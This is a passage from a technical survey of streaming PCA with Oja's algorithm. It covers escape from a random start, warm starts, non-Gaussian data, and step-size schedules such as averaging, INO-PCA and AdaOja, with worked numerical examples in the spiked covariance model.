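The captions of the paper's last two tables both give δ = 0.2, which is a misprint. The numbers in the tables are for δ = 0.6 and δ = 1.

### A weak signal

These simulations all have a gap of at least 1. If the gap θ² is 0.1, the top eigenvalue is 1.1 and all the others are 1. The step-size limit drops to δ = 0.2, and δ = 0.1 needs the fewest samples. The factor 1/θ⁴ is now 100, so even with that δ, a run in 10,000 dimensions needs about 9.2 million samples, and it then levels off at an overlap of 0.69. Leveling off at 0.97 would take δ = 0.01 and about 48 million samples.

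A gap ten times smaller thus requires a hundred times as many samples, whereas with a known matrix it requires about ten times as many steps. One factor of ten comes from slower growth at a given step size. The other comes from the step size, which has to shrink along with the gap to keep the effect of sampling noise smaller than the signal.

The limit on δ depends on θ, so someone who does not know θ may set δ too high. For example, δ = 0.25 works well when θ = 1 but is above the limit when θ² = 0.1. In that case the run never escapes its random start, and its overlap behaves much like that of a run that only needs more data.

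### Where the first overlap comes from

The overlap that later grows comes from the noise as well as the random start. Suppose a run starts exactly on the equator, with ρ = 0. The terms in α and β are then zero, but the noise term is not. With θ = 1, δ = 1 and d = 10,000, noise from the first 10,000 samples produces an overlap of about 0.014, more than a typical random start provides.

Dey calculates how much each source contributes. Shortly before the threshold, the overlap is approximately normally distributed. In units in which the random start contributes a variance of 1, the noise contributes

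δ(1 + θ²)/(2θ² − δ).

For θ = 1 and δ = 1, this ratio is 2, so the noise contributes two thirds of the variance. At δ = 0.1 the ratio is 0.105, and the noise contributes about a tenth. The random start's share of the variance always equals ρ*², the square of the plateau value.

Based on these shares, an exactly orthogonal start delays the escape by about 4,000 samples out of 92,000 at δ = 1, and by about 124,000 out of 485,000 at δ = 0.1. The delay is longer at δ = 0.1 because smaller steps bring in less noise, so the run depends more on its start.

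The noise also affects whether the run finds v₁ or −v₁. Dey notes that the sign of the starting overlap does not determine the final sign. With the shares above, the two signs agree in about 90 per cent of runs at δ = 0.1 and in about 70 per cent at δ = 1. The noise has most of its effect early, because later growth amplifies early random changes. At δ = 1, about nine tenths of the noise's contribution comes from the first 23,000 samples, long before the overlap is large enough to notice. The sign has no meaning for PCA, but anyone averaging several runs has to align their signs first.

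Near the threshold the size of the overlap is random too. For n = n* + s·d samples, where s is a fixed number, Dey proves that as d grows |ρ| approaches the random value

ρ*·e^(αs)·|G| / √(ρ*⁴ + e^(2αs)·G²),

where G is a standard normal number. For θ = 1 and δ = 1, this means that half of all runs have an overlap between 0.40 and 0.55 when they reach n*, and one run in twenty is still below 0.11. At δ = 0.1 the middle half lies between 0.32 and 0.75. To test the formula, Dey solved it for G and applied the result to the 100 simulated overlaps at n* for each setting, in 10,000 dimensions. The values followed a standard normal distribution closely.

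The proof divides the run into two stages. In the first, the overlap is so small that the ρ³ term is negligible, so the overlap is a sum of the amplified start and the amplified noise. By the end of this stage, the overlap still tends to zero as d grows, but it is much larger than 1/√d. In the second stage, new noise is too small to matter, so the overlap follows a smooth curve up to ρ*, and runs differ only in where they enter that curve.

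In practical dimensions, the change at the threshold is gradual. The overlap takes d/α samples to grow by a factor of e, which is 20,000 in the example with δ = 1, or more than a fifth of n*. This fraction is 2/log(d), which falls so slowly that it is still about a seventh at d = 1,000,000. According to the formula, the middle half of runs pass an overlap of 0.41 between about 67,000 and 93,000 samples, and one in twenty needs more than 125,000. A budget of exactly n* samples is therefore too small if only one run is possible.

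### Search, descent and the information exponent

Ben Arous and colleagues call the part of a run before the escape the search phase and the part after it the descent phase. In their theory, the length of the search phase depends on the information exponent of the average loss, which is the lowest positive power of the overlap ρ in the loss's expansion around the equator. For PCA the average loss is −θ²ρ² − 1, so the exponent is 2.

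If the exponent is k, the overlap ρ changes by about (δ/d)·c·ρ^(k−1) per step on average, where c is a constant. When k is 1, this change does not depend on ρ, and a run leaves the equator after a number of samples proportional to d. When k is 2, the change is proportional to ρ, so the overlap grows exponentially, which leads to the factor of log(d). When k is 3, the change is proportional to ρ², so at ρ = 0.01 it is a hundred times smaller than when k is 2.

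Noise further increases the number of steps needed at higher exponents. After n steps, the accumulated noise is about δ√n/d. To keep it below the starting value of 1/√d, a run has to take smaller steps, and therefore more of them. The total is about d^(k−1) samples for k ≥ 3, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, an exponent of 3 requires about 100 million samples.

In one experiment, the task was to find v₁ in 3,000 dimensions from samples x and responses f(xᵀv₁), with f known. With f(z) = z², whose exponent is 2, four runs from random starts spent most of their 300,000 samples near zero overlap and did not rise together. When runs started with an overlap of 0.5, their overlap rose quickly and stayed close to the noise-free curve. A small change to the function can alter the exponent. Both z and z³ have an exponent of 1, but z³ − 3z has an exponent of 3. The theory also covers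 data from two clusters centred at v₁ and −v₁. The exponent is 2 if the clusters are equally common and 1 if they are not, in which case the mean of the data already points along the axis between them.

For PCA, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that far fewer than d·log(d) samples are not enough and that far more than d·(log d)² are. They expected d·log(d) to be the true order, and Dey's result confirms this for Gaussian data and gives the constant. Ben Arous and colleagues let δ shrink slowly as the dimension grows, so their runs approach full alignment, while Dey's runs keep δ constant and stop at ρ*.

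### The price of using each sample once

Ordinary PCA averages xxᵀ over all the samples and computes the top eigenvector of the result. It too has a threshold in the spiked model, and Dey compares the two. The eigenvector of the average has a lasting overlap with v₁ only if n/d exceeds 1/θ⁴. Above that, its overlap is

√(1 − (1 + θ²)/(θ²(θ²n/d + 1))).

With θ = 1 and d = 10,000, ordinary PCA needs at least 10,000 samples to find anything. Its overlap is 0.58 with 20,000 samples, the same as the plateau of Oja's algorithm at δ = 1, and 0.90 with 92,000, when a typical run of Oja's algorithm is just reaching its plateau. The sample threshold is d/θ⁴ for ordinary PCA and d·log(d)/θ⁴ for Oja's algorithm with its best step size. Dey calls the shared constant 1/θ⁴ a curious coincidence and does not explain it.

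The extra factor of log(d) arises because Oja's algorithm uses each sample only once, so it needs new data for every stage of growth. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that gradient descent on stored data also takes about log(d) time to escape from a random start, but it reuses the same samples at every step and so does not need more of them.

According to *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026), a single pass over the data also needs at least about d·log(d) samples in other problems with an information exponent of 2, for any step size up to order 1/d. The paper studies whether full-batch gradient descent, which reuses every sample, can avoid the logarithm. Reuse can matter even more for higher exponents. In *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), the learner takes two gradient steps on each sample. With very small steps it needs as many samples as the single-pass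 method, but with steps of order 1/d or larger it can need only about d, apart from logarithmic factors. The information exponent therefore measures how hard a problem is for a particular way of using the data.

Oja's algorithm needs extra samples, but it saves memory because it stores only w. Keeping the example's 20,000 samples for reuse would take 200 million numbers.

### Warm starts

A warm start is a starting vector whose overlap with v₁ does not shrink as d grows. It removes the search phase, and much of the theory assumes one. Wang and Lu (2016), in *Online Learning for Sparse PCA in High Dimensions*, had already derived Dey's recursion without the noise term. In the notation used here, with time t = n/d, the overlap follows

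dρ/dt = αρ − βρ³,

and the solution from a starting overlap ρ₀ is

ρ² = α/(β + (α/ρ₀² − β)·e^(−2αt)).

This gives the same plateau and the same step-size limit of 2θ². At that limit, α is zero and the overlap decays to zero as 1/√t. The derivation requires ρ₀ to stay bounded away from zero as d grows.

Their simulations in 10,000 dimensions, averaged over 120 runs, matched the equation, but the starting vector was favourable. About 5 per cent of the hidden vector's entries were non-zero, all of them positive, and the starting vector's entries also had a positive mean. This gives an overlap of about 0.16. A uniformly random direction in that many dimensions practically never has an overlap that large.

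The proof does not cover a typical random overlap, but we can put one into the equation to see how far off its prediction is. With θ = 1, δ = 1 and ρ₀ = 0.01, the equation predicts that the overlap passes 0.41 after about 81,000 samples, while Dey's formula gives a median of 78,000. So the equation gives a good estimate of how long a typical run takes, but it leaves out the wide spread between runs.

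By the same equation, at δ = 0.1, a warm start at an overlap of 0.5 reaches 0.9 after about 164,000 samples, while a start at 0.01 takes about 592,000. The difference grows with the dimension, because a warm start takes a number of samples proportional to d, without the logarithmic factor of a random start.

Shamir (2015), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for PCA*, summarized the effect of the start with a number p, an upper bound on 1/ρ₀². For a warm start, p does not depend on d, and for a random start it is about d. When there is a gap, the guaranteed error in the Rayleigh quotient is proportional to p divided by the number of samples, ignoring logarithms. This guarantee holds only with probability about 1/p, which is about one run in 10,000 for a random start in 10,000 dimensions. Shamir suspected that the low probability came from the proof, not the algorithm, and suggested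 repeating the run about p times as a formal remedy. Dey's theorem confirms the suspicion for the spiked model, where almost every run escapes once it is well past n*.

Shamir also proposed computing a better start from the data by drawing a random vector w, averaging x(xᵀw) over an initial set of samples, and rescaling the result. This approximates one step of power iteration. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, one exact step shrinks all but the first few components to almost nothing, so it typically yields a large overlap with v₁. In the spiked model with θ = 1 in 10,000 dimensions, it only doubles the component along v₁, from about 0.01 to 0.02. The gain depends on the numerical rank of A, the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by λ₁², which is about 1.08 in the first case and about 2,500 in the second.

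Ordinary PCA on a first batch gives a better starting vector if there is enough memory to run it. In the spiked model with θ = 1 and d = 10,000, a batch of 20,000 samples gives an overlap of 0.58, and Oja's algorithm can continue from there with a small step size. The batch has to be larger than d/θ⁴, so it needs more than a million samples when θ² = 0.1.

Many analyses assume a good start. *Factor Augmented High-Dimensional SGD* (2026) requires a starting distance of at most ½ from the target subspace and describes such a condition as standard. If the distance is the sine of the angle, as is usual, a single vector needs a starting overlap of at least 0.87. This kind of guarantee covers only the descent, which uses the smaller part of the data in high dimensions. *First Efficient Convergence for Streaming k-PCA* (2016) reports that when Oja's algorithm is used to find k eigenvectors at once,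 the slow initial phase dominates the running time unless the required error is below 1/k. The paper's remedy is to start with half of the k vectors and add the others in stages.

### Unequal eigenvalues and data that are not Gaussian

Dey's constants depend on two simplifications: all eigenvalues below the first are equal, and the data are Gaussian. When the lower eigenvalues differ, we can repeat the calculation for one step. Let λ̄ be the average eigenvalue, and suppose that no small group of eigenvalues accounts for much of the total. Near a random start, the overlap then grows at an average rate per step of

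η(λ₁ − λ̄) − η²dλ̄²/2.

The step-size limit for the early growth therefore depends on the average eigenvalue, not on λ₂. As without noise, the iterate can leave the equator without aligning with v₁. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 2, 1.99 and 1 for all the others, a run at δ = 1 in 10,000 dimensions escapes about as quickly as in the spiked model with θ = 1. It then takes about a million samples to reduce the share of v₂ relative to v₁ by a factor of e, more than ten times as many as the escape took.

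Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion Approximations for Online Principal Component Estimation and Global Convergence*, allow arbitrary lower eigenvalues. They keep the dimension fixed and let the step size go to zero, and they assume that the samples have bounded length. They describe three phases. In the first, noise moves w away from a saddle, even if the run starts exactly there. In the second, w crosses quickly towards v₁ along a nearly deterministic path, and in the third it converges and then fluctuates around v₁. For a start at the eigenvector v_k, the first phase takes about

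log(1/η)/(2η(λ₁ − λ_k))

steps. The third takes about as long when λ_k is λ₂, so a run from a cold start is about twice as long as one from a warm start.

Their noise term relies on the components of a sample along different eigenvectors varying independently, as they do in Gaussian data. In Balsubramani and colleagues' example, every sample lies along a single axis, so the components are not independent and the noise does not push a run on the equator towards v₁. Ben Arous and colleagues warn that their own theory also needs an extra condition on the noise to cover starts on the equator.

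Li and colleagues find that the final error, 1 − ρ², is about η times the sum of λ₁λ_k/(2(λ₁ − λ_k)) over all the lower eigenvalues. In the spiked model this comes to δ(1 + θ²)/(2θ²), and Dey's plateau gives the same expression divided by 1 + δ/2. With θ = 1, the two values are 0.100 and 0.095 at δ = 0.1, but 1 and 0.67 at δ = 1. In the second case the fixed-dimension formula predicts no alignment, while ρ actually levels off at 0.58. That formula is accurate only when both η and δ are small.

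A random start also works for general covariances, although the results are less exact. In *Streaming PCA: Matching Matrix Bernstein and Near-Optimal Finite Sample Guarantees for Oja's Algorithm*, Jain, Jin and colleagues (2016) prove a guarantee for a single pass from a uniformly random start that holds with probability ¾. Running several copies and taking a geometric median of their results makes failure less likely, because a few failed copies cannot move the median far. Escape times also vary between runs in the spiked model, which is another reason to run more than one copy.

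If the data contain several strong directions, one can look for all of them together. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*, studied a related model in which each observation is a noisy matrix with several hidden directions, and updated the same number of perpendicular vectors together. The method recovers each direction if their strengths differ enough, but only the subspace they span if the strengths are equal.

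The growth rate α also holds for non-Gaussian data with the right covariance, as long as each sample's squared length stays close to d. Many distributions meet both conditions, but heavy-tailed ones do not. Suppose each Gaussian sample is multiplied by its own random factor, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The covariance stays the same, but the effect of sampling noise is multiplied by the factor's average fourth power, which is 3. As a result, the step-size limit falls to 2θ²/3 and the smallest possible number of samples triples.

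Ben Arous and colleagues' result for PCA needs only a bound on the tenth moments of the coordinates, so the order of d·log(d) does not depend on the data being Gaussian. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, compare Gaussian noise with other noise that has independent coordinates and the same mean and variance, for a broad class of gradient methods without rescaling. They show that the overlap follows the same smooth curve after the escape for both kinds of noise, provided the start and the hidden vector have no entries much larger than 1/√d. If the start is concentrated on a few coordinates, the curve can differ.

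The random fluctuations around the curve's resting points, including the equator, can differ between data distributions. Gheissari and Jagannath's counterexample involves a different learning problem, so PCA may behave better. But for data that are clearly not Gaussian, the plateau ρ* is more reliable than the exact distribution of overlaps near the threshold.

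## Setting the step size after the escape

A run with large steps escapes quickly but levels off at a low overlap with the top eigenvector. Smaller steps make the final result more accurate but the escape slower, so a run can get both benefits by starting with large steps and lowering them later. How fast to lower them depends on the eigenvalue gap, which is usually unknown.

### Forgetting the start and collecting noise

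The error of a run, 1 − ρ², has two sources: what is left of the random start, and the noise of the samples. Jain and colleagues bounded both for any sequence of sufficiently small step sizes η₁, …, ηₙ, and Pham and colleagues gave a sharper version in October 2026. For a single vector it reads

1 − ρ² ≤ C · [ d·exp(−2g(η₁ + … + ηₙ)) + σ² · Σᵢ ηᵢ² · exp(−2g(ηᵢ₊₁ + … + ηₙ)) ],

where C depends only on the failure probability one accepts. The quantity σ² is the variance of the noise that mixes v₁ with the other directions. It is the average of (xᵀv₁)²(xᵀvⱼ)², summed over j from 2 to d. For Gaussian data this equals λ₁(λ₂ + … + λ_d), which is about (1 + θ²)d in the spiked model.

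The term with the factor d comes from the random starting vector, which has about d times as much squared length perpendicular to v₁ as along it. This ratio shrinks at the noise-free rate, by a factor of exp(−2g) per unit of summed step size. The decay depends only on the sum of the step sizes, so one large step shrinks the ratio as much as ten steps a tenth as large.

The σ² term comes from noise in the samples. Sample i adds about ηᵢ²σ² to the error, and every later step shrinks that contribution at the same rate as it shrinks the initial error, so noise from early samples fades while noise from the last few remains almost unchanged.

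With a constant step size, the contributions form a geometric series that sums to σ²η/(2g), the error floor. Halving η halves this floor but doubles the number of samples needed for the effect of the starting point to fade. In the spiked model, the floor equals the final error that Li and colleagues found for small steps, and it agrees with Dey's plateau when δ is small.

The bound has two conditions. First, no step may exceed 1/(4L), where L is λ₁ plus the largest possible deviation of xxᵀ from A. L is roughly the squared length of the longest sample, about 10,000 in the example, so δ can be at most about 0.25. Second, Lλ₁ times the sum of the squared step sizes must stay below a small constant, but this product is about 18 for a run of 92,000 samples at δ = 1. The bound therefore does not cover the fastest escape, where Dey's analysis is more useful. The bound is most useful once the steps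 are small.

### The run as one product of random matrices

A natural proof would follow the overlap from sample to sample. Jain and colleagues explain why this is awkward: an early step may leave w exactly perpendicular to v₁, and from there even perfect samples would not help. They look at the whole run at once. Each update multiplies w by I + ηxxᵀ, and the rescaling can wait until the end, so the final vector is Bw₀ divided by its length, with

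B = (I + ηₙxₙxₙᵀ) ⋯ (I + η₁x₁x₁ᵀ).

Oja's algorithm can be viewed as a single step of power iteration with the random matrix B, from a random start independent of B. This step succeeds when B sends much more squared length into the direction v₁ than into all other directions combined.

On average, the squared length going into v₁, summed over all starting directions, begins at 1 and grows at least about as fast as exp(2λ₁ · sum of steps). The squared length going into the other directions begins at d − 1 and grows on its own at a rate of at most 2λ₂. Sample i also moves a share ηᵢ²σ² of the squared length accumulated in v₁ into the other directions. Dividing the squared length in the other directions by the squared length in v₁ gives the two terms of the bound. The exponent 2g is the difference between the growth rates 2λ₁ and 2λ₂.

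Besides the averages, the argument needs a bound on the variance, because the amount going into v₁ could by chance fall far below its mean. The relative variance of this amount is at most exp(10Lλ₁ · sum of squared steps) − 1, which explains the condition on the squared steps. The random start matters only through the small chance that w₀ is nearly perpendicular to the direction that B turns into v₁.

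Jain and colleagues measured noise by the variance of xxᵀ in its worst direction, which is positive even when all the samples lie exactly along v₁ and differ only in length. Pham and colleagues' measure, σ², is zero in that case, as it should be, because any one sample already gives the answer. *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA* (August 2026) had noted that most existing error bounds do not vanish for data of exactly low rank. Pham and colleagues' bound only partly fixes this, because the term for the start remains.

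*Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates* (Gu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a second proof, which compares B with its mean, the product of the matrices I + ηᵢA. This mean is the noise-free run, so the error splits into the error of gradient ascent with a known matrix and the relative distance between B and its mean. The square of that distance is at most exp(V · sum of squared steps) − 1, where V is the worst-direction variance. The proof requires a bound on the variance of the samples but not on their individual lengths. It also works without a gap, the case the next section covers.

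### A constant step, then steps of 1/(gt)

The best step size at a given moment follows from the equation for the overlap in the spiked model. Demir and Doğan maximise the growth of ρ over the step size and obtain

δ = θ²(1 − ρ²)/(1 + θ²ρ²).

Near the equator, the formula gives a step size of θ², which produces the fastest escape. Near v₁, the step size is proportional to the remaining error. If the error after t samples is σ²/(g²t), the formula gives η = 1/(gt). The ideal run therefore keeps its step size almost constant until the overlap is substantial, then lowers it as 1/t.

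This rule is idealized because it uses the overlap, which nobody can observe, but it shows how much a changing step size can save. The table uses the smooth equation for the overlap with θ = 1, d = 10,000 and a starting overlap of 0.01. For each target, the fixed step size is the one that reaches it soonest.

| Target error 1 − ρ² | Best fixed step | Best step at every moment | Ordinary PCA on stored samples |
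|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 753,000 | 294,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.01 | 8.8 million | 2.1 million | 2.0 million |

At the stricter target, one pass with the ideal steps needs only about 6 per cent more samples than ordinary PCA. The escape still takes about 100,000 samples, but that is now a small part of the run.

Pham and colleagues give a schedule of this shape that does not use the overlap. It has a constant step size, of order g/(Lλ₁·log d), for a number of samples of order Lλ₁·log²(d)/g². After that, the step at s samples into the second stage is

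η = 6/(g(t₀ + s)),

where the offset t₀ is of order Lλ₁/g² and keeps the first of these steps from being too large. The constant stage is there because a start fades exponentially under constant steps. Under steps of c/(gt) it fades only as a power, since the steps add up to (c/g)·ln n and exp(−2c·ln n) is n to the power −2c.

Jain and colleagues had used only the second formula, from a random start. With a large offset t₀, the step size 6/(g(t₀ + t)) hardly changes during the first t₀ samples, so those samples serve as the constant stage. The factor 6 makes the error from the random start shrink as d(t₀/n)¹², which is below 1/n² once n exceeds t₀^1.2 · d^0.1.

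Either way the error ends up of order

σ²/(g²n).

In the spiked model with θ = 1 and d = 10,000, the error is 0.02 after a million samples. With θ² = 0.1, reaching an error of 0.01 would take about 110 million samples.

This rate is optimal in its dependence on the noise, the gap and the number of samples. Gu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, any method needs at least about V/(g² · error) samples on some problem, however much memory it uses. In the spiked model, where V and σ² are nearly equal, ordinary PCA also has error σ²/(g²n), with the same constant, when n is much larger than d. The bound for Jain and colleagues' schedule is smaller than the standard bound for ordinary PCA by a factor of log d, but a smaller proven bound does not mean that Oja's algorithm is more accurate.

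The constant still depends on c. With steps of c/(gt), the noise part of the error is σ²/(g²n) times c²/(2c − 1), a factor that also appears in Jain and colleagues' theorem. The factor is smallest, exactly 1, at c = 1. Both schedules use c = 6, where it is about 3.3. The proofs use this larger value to ensure that the influence of the starting point fades, but they then need about three times as many samples for the same noise error.

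### The cost of misjudging the gap

The schedule needs g, and guessing too high can slow the rate at which the error falls, while guessing too low does not. Suppose the guess is G and the steps are 1/(Gt), so that c = g/G. If c is above ½, the noise part eventually dominates and the error falls as 1/n. If c is below ½, both parts fall as n^(−2c), because the steps add up too slowly to shrink the starting error or the noise from the early samples any faster.

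| Guessed gap | c | Error after many samples |
|---|---|---|
| g/10 | 10 | 5.3 · σ²/(g²n) |
| g/2 | 2 | 1.33 · σ²/(g²n) |
| g | 1 | σ²/(g²n) |
| 1.5g | 0.67 | 1.33 · σ²/(g²n) |
| 2g | 0.5 | (ln n)/4 · σ²/(g²n) |
| 10g | 0.1 | proportional to n^(−0.2) |

The step size η = 1/t is right for a gap of 1. If the true gap is 0.1, going from a thousand samples to a million reduces the error by a factor of 4, while a correct schedule would reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. A tenfold reduction with η = 1/t takes 100,000 times as many samples. The slow rate is not an artefact of the proof, because the same steps also give it when the matrix is known. In that case, the ratio of the component along v₂ to the one along v₁ shrinks as n^(−0.1), and its square as n^(−0.2).

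It is therefore better to guess the gap too small than too large. If the guess is ten times too small, the run needs about five times as many samples. It also needs a longer start, because the steps are ten times larger and the 1/t stage has to begin later to keep them stable. If the guess is ten times too large, the run looks finished because the steps are small and the vector is steady, but the error is still large.

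Jain and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they had "essentially assumed an oracle" for the step sizes, and they left open how to choose them from the data. Many guarantees still take the gap as given. For example, Düngler and Sanyal (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Adaptive Private k-PCA*, study versions of Oja's algorithm that add noise to protect individual records. In their basic guarantee, the number of data batches depends on λ₁/g, and they prove only that suitable step sizes exist.

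### Averaging the iterates

One remedy is to keep the steps larger than 1/(gt) for every possible gap g, then average the vectors from the run to remove the extra noise. This is called Polyak–Ruppert averaging.

Near v₁, let e be the component of w along another eigenvector vⱼ, and let gⱼ = λ₁ − λⱼ. One step changes e to e − ηgⱼe + ηξ, where ξ is the noise of the sample in that direction. Solving for e gives

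gⱼe = ξ − (change in e)/η.

When we average over N steps, the changes in e mostly cancel, because they add up to the difference between its last and first values. The average of e is therefore about the average of ξ divided by gⱼ. Its variance is the variance of ξ divided by gⱼ²N, which does not depend on the step size. The sum of these variances over all directions is at most σ²/(g²N), the rate of the well-tuned schedule.

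The steps must be large enough for the effect of the starting point to die out, and small enough to keep w near v₁. Pham and colleagues use η = t^(−γ) with γ between ½ and 1. For γ = 2/3 the steps add up to about 3n^(1/3), so with a gap of 0.1 the effect of the start fades as exp(−0.6n^(1/3)). After a million samples that factor is about 10⁻²⁶, compared with 0.06 for steps of 1/t. The last vector of such a run has a noise error of about 0.0005σ², and averaging over the second half of the run reduces it to about 0.0002σ². Averaging helps more as n grows, because the error of the last vector falls as n^(−2/3) and that of the average as 1/n.

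*Averaging Stochastic Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds* had already shown in 2018 that averaging gives streaming PCA the optimal rate without knowing the eigenvalue gap. Pham and colleagues start from a random vector, so they must first find a warm start. They split the first half of the data into blocks, run Oja's algorithm on each from its own random start with a constant step size proportional to n^(−γ), and keep the result closest to a majority of the others. Starting from that result, they run the algorithm on the second half with step sizes t^(−γ) and average the vectors as they come, flipping the sign of any that points away from the current average. The method still stores a few vectors of length d per block.

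The leading term of the resulting error is σ²/(g²n), up to a constant. Its more exact form matches the variance of the maximum likelihood estimator, which is the smallest possible. The remaining terms fall faster, as n^(−4/3) for γ = 2/3, but have larger constants, so the result describes long runs.

The required run length still depends on the gap g. With γ = 2/3, and ignoring constants and logarithms of the failure probability, the guarantee requires n to exceed both (log(dn)/g)³ and (Lλ₁)³. A gap ten times smaller raises the first bound a thousandfold. Someone who does not know the gap can run the method but cannot tell whether n is large enough for the guarantee.

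The steps t^(−γ) also do not adjust to the scale of the data. Multiplying all the data by 10 multiplies A by 100, so the same step size has 100 times the effect. In the spiked model with d = 10,000, where L is about 10,000, t^(−2/3) falls below the limit 1/(4L) only after 8 million samples, and the cube of Lλ₁ is 8 trillion at θ = 1. Splitting the data into blocks further increases the number of samples needed. For a failure probability of 5 per cent the method makes 106 blocks, so each run in the first half has to escape using less than half a per cent of the data.

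The tests avoid the problem of scale by dividing every input by its length. Pham and colleagues take the difference of two samples and rescale it to length 1. This preserves the eigenvectors when the data have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, and also handles samples of very different lengths. They simulated data whose lengths have no finite mean, in 20 and 30 dimensions, with gaps between 0.20 and 0.46 after the rescaling. The average error fell as 1/n once n, the number of samples, reached 1,600. In up to 400 dimensions, the error again depended on the noise variance and the gap, not on the dimension itself. The two comparison methods, batch estimators that process many vectors at a time, were more accurate by a constant factor. In 4,000 dimensions they needed 282 and 295 megabytes of working memory, compared with 0.34 megabytes for the averaged run.

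The largest test looked for five eigenvectors using counts of 27,998 genes in each of 1.3 million mouse brain cells. On held-out cells, the averaged run captured 7.856% of the squared length of the rescaled differences after one pass, which took 192 seconds. A batch method that made many passes captured 7.879% in 1,014 seconds.

These results support the rate and the savings in memory. They do not compare the averaged schedule with a badly tuned 1/t schedule, so they do not measure what averaging itself contributes. The score in the mouse data is also a kind of Rayleigh quotient, which changes little when eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues mix. Rescaling to length 1 shrinks the gap as the dimension grows, as it did for Chou and Wang's samples. With θ = 1, a single spike in 10,000 dimensions has a gap of about 0.0001, far smaller than any in the simulations.

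### Letting the length of the vector set the step

A second remedy is Demir and Doğan's update without rescaling, which they call INO-PCA. For a stream of samples it reads

w ← w + (δ/d)(x(xᵀw)/‖w‖ − w).

The direction of w then moves exactly as it does in Oja's algorithm with step size δ/‖w‖, while the length follows its own equation. When the overlap is near zero, the length settles at (1 + √(1 + 2δ))/2, which is 1.21 for δ = 0.5. As w turns towards v₁, the length grows to λ₁ = 1 + θ², just as it does without noise, even though the alignment remains imperfect. The effective step size therefore falls from δ/1.21 to δ/(1 + θ²) without a schedule.

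We can calculate the gain from this for θ = 1 and d = 10,000 by inserting these effective steps into Dey's formulas. The calculation assumes that the escape matches that of Oja's algorithm with a suitably rescaled step, as Demir and Doğan expect.

| Method | Samples to the threshold | Final overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Oja's algorithm, δ = 0.5 | 123,000 | 0.77 |
| INO-PCA, δ = 0.5 | 140,000 | 0.88 |
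| Oja's algorithm, δ = 0.25 | 211,000 | 0.88 |

INO-PCA reaches the accuracy of the smaller step with a third fewer samples. Simulations in 10,000 dimensions, with 20 runs per curve, agree with the predicted final overlaps. INO-PCA also works with a weaker signal than Oja's algorithm, requiring θ² above 0.207 instead of 0.25 at δ = 0.5.

A small starting length can speed up the beginning further from a warm start, and Demir and Doğan find that ‖w‖ = δ/θ² is the best choice. But from a random start, the length stops depending on its initial value within about d/δ samples (20,000 in the example), long before the escape.

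The gain is small unless the signal is strong compared with the noise. With θ² = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the length goes from 1.05 to 1.10, so the effective step falls by only 5 per cent and the method is almost Oja's algorithm with a fixed step. Because the length measures λ₁, rescaling all the samples leaves the final effective step unchanged. But two problems with λ₁ = 2 and second eigenvalues of 1 and 1.99 produce the same final length, so the length does not measure the gap.

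The user also has to choose δ, and at any fixed δ an error remains. Demir and Doğan's analysis assumes the spiked model and a starting overlap that does not shrink as d grows. In their test on a set of face photographs, INO-PCA did better than Oja's algorithm throughout, but they chose both step sizes by searching for the smallest error at the 4,000th step, which requires knowing the true eigenvector. Their adaptive variant, which they describe as an "oracle benchmark", is the ideal rule from the table above with the true overlap and signal strength as inputs.

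### AdaOja

The third remedy takes the step size from the gradients themselves. Henriksen and Ward (2019), in *AdaOja*, adapted AdaGrad, a common rule in machine learning that divides by the accumulated size of past gradients. With G the gradient estimate x(xᵀw), or its average over a small batch, the rule is

b² ← b² + ‖G‖², then w ← w + G/b, then rescale w to length 1.

The user supplies only the initial b, about 10⁻⁵, which is so small that it stops mattering after one step. Rescaling the data multiplies G and b by the same factor, so the rule does not depend on the data's units.

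In the spiked model with single samples, ‖G‖² averages about dR, so after t samples b is about √(dRt) and the step size is about 1/√(dRt), or δ ≈ √(d/(Rt)). δ starts far above the limit of 2θ² and falls below it after about d/(4θ⁴) samples, and from then on the overlap can grow. This takes about 2,500 samples for θ² = 1 and 250,000 for θ² = 0.1.

AdaOja's step passes through every size, so it passes through the useful range whatever θ is. Putting its schedule into the equation for early growth suggests that in 10,000 dimensions AdaOja takes about 1.3 times as many samples to escape as the best fixed step at θ = 1, and about 1.4 times as many at θ² = 0.1. The two best fixed steps differ by a factor of ten, and finding them requires knowing θ.

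After the escape, AdaOja's steps are too large. The error floor σ²η/(2g) becomes √(λ₁d/n)/(2g), which falls only as 1/√n. For θ = 1 and d = 10,000, the error is about 0.07 after a million samples and 0.007 after 100 million, while steps of 1/(gt) would give 0.02 and 0.0002. AdaOja is still much safer than a mistuned 1/t schedule because its error falls as 1/√n even when the gap is small, although the error is still inversely proportional to the gap.

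Henriksen and Ward compared AdaOja with steps of c/t and c/√t over a wide range of constants c. On spiked data with 10,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, AdaOja matched or beat the best constant for nearly every noise level and number of eigenvectors. On three collections of text documents, with between 1,500 and 39,861 samples, it beat all 21 constants for both schedules, most of which did badly. On 50,000 small images it came very close to ordinary PCA. AdaOja performed about as well as History PCA, which combines Oja's algorithm with power iteration on blocks of data, and was less sensitive to batch size than a streaming version of power iteration. Adam and RMSProp, two other popular rules from machine learning, failed completely when applied in the same way.

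The AdaOja experiments were short, with at most ten samples per dimension on the spiked data, so the slower late rate would have been hard to see. They measured how much variance the found directions capture, partly because this measure does not penalise confusing two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues. That is sensible for compressing data, but it leaves open whether AdaOja finds v₁ itself when the gap is small.

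The paper that introduced AdaOja did not prove that it converges. *On the Optimality of the Oja's Algorithm for Online PCA* (2021) analyses step-size schedules set in advance and leaves open how much adaptive step sizes can speed up convergence.

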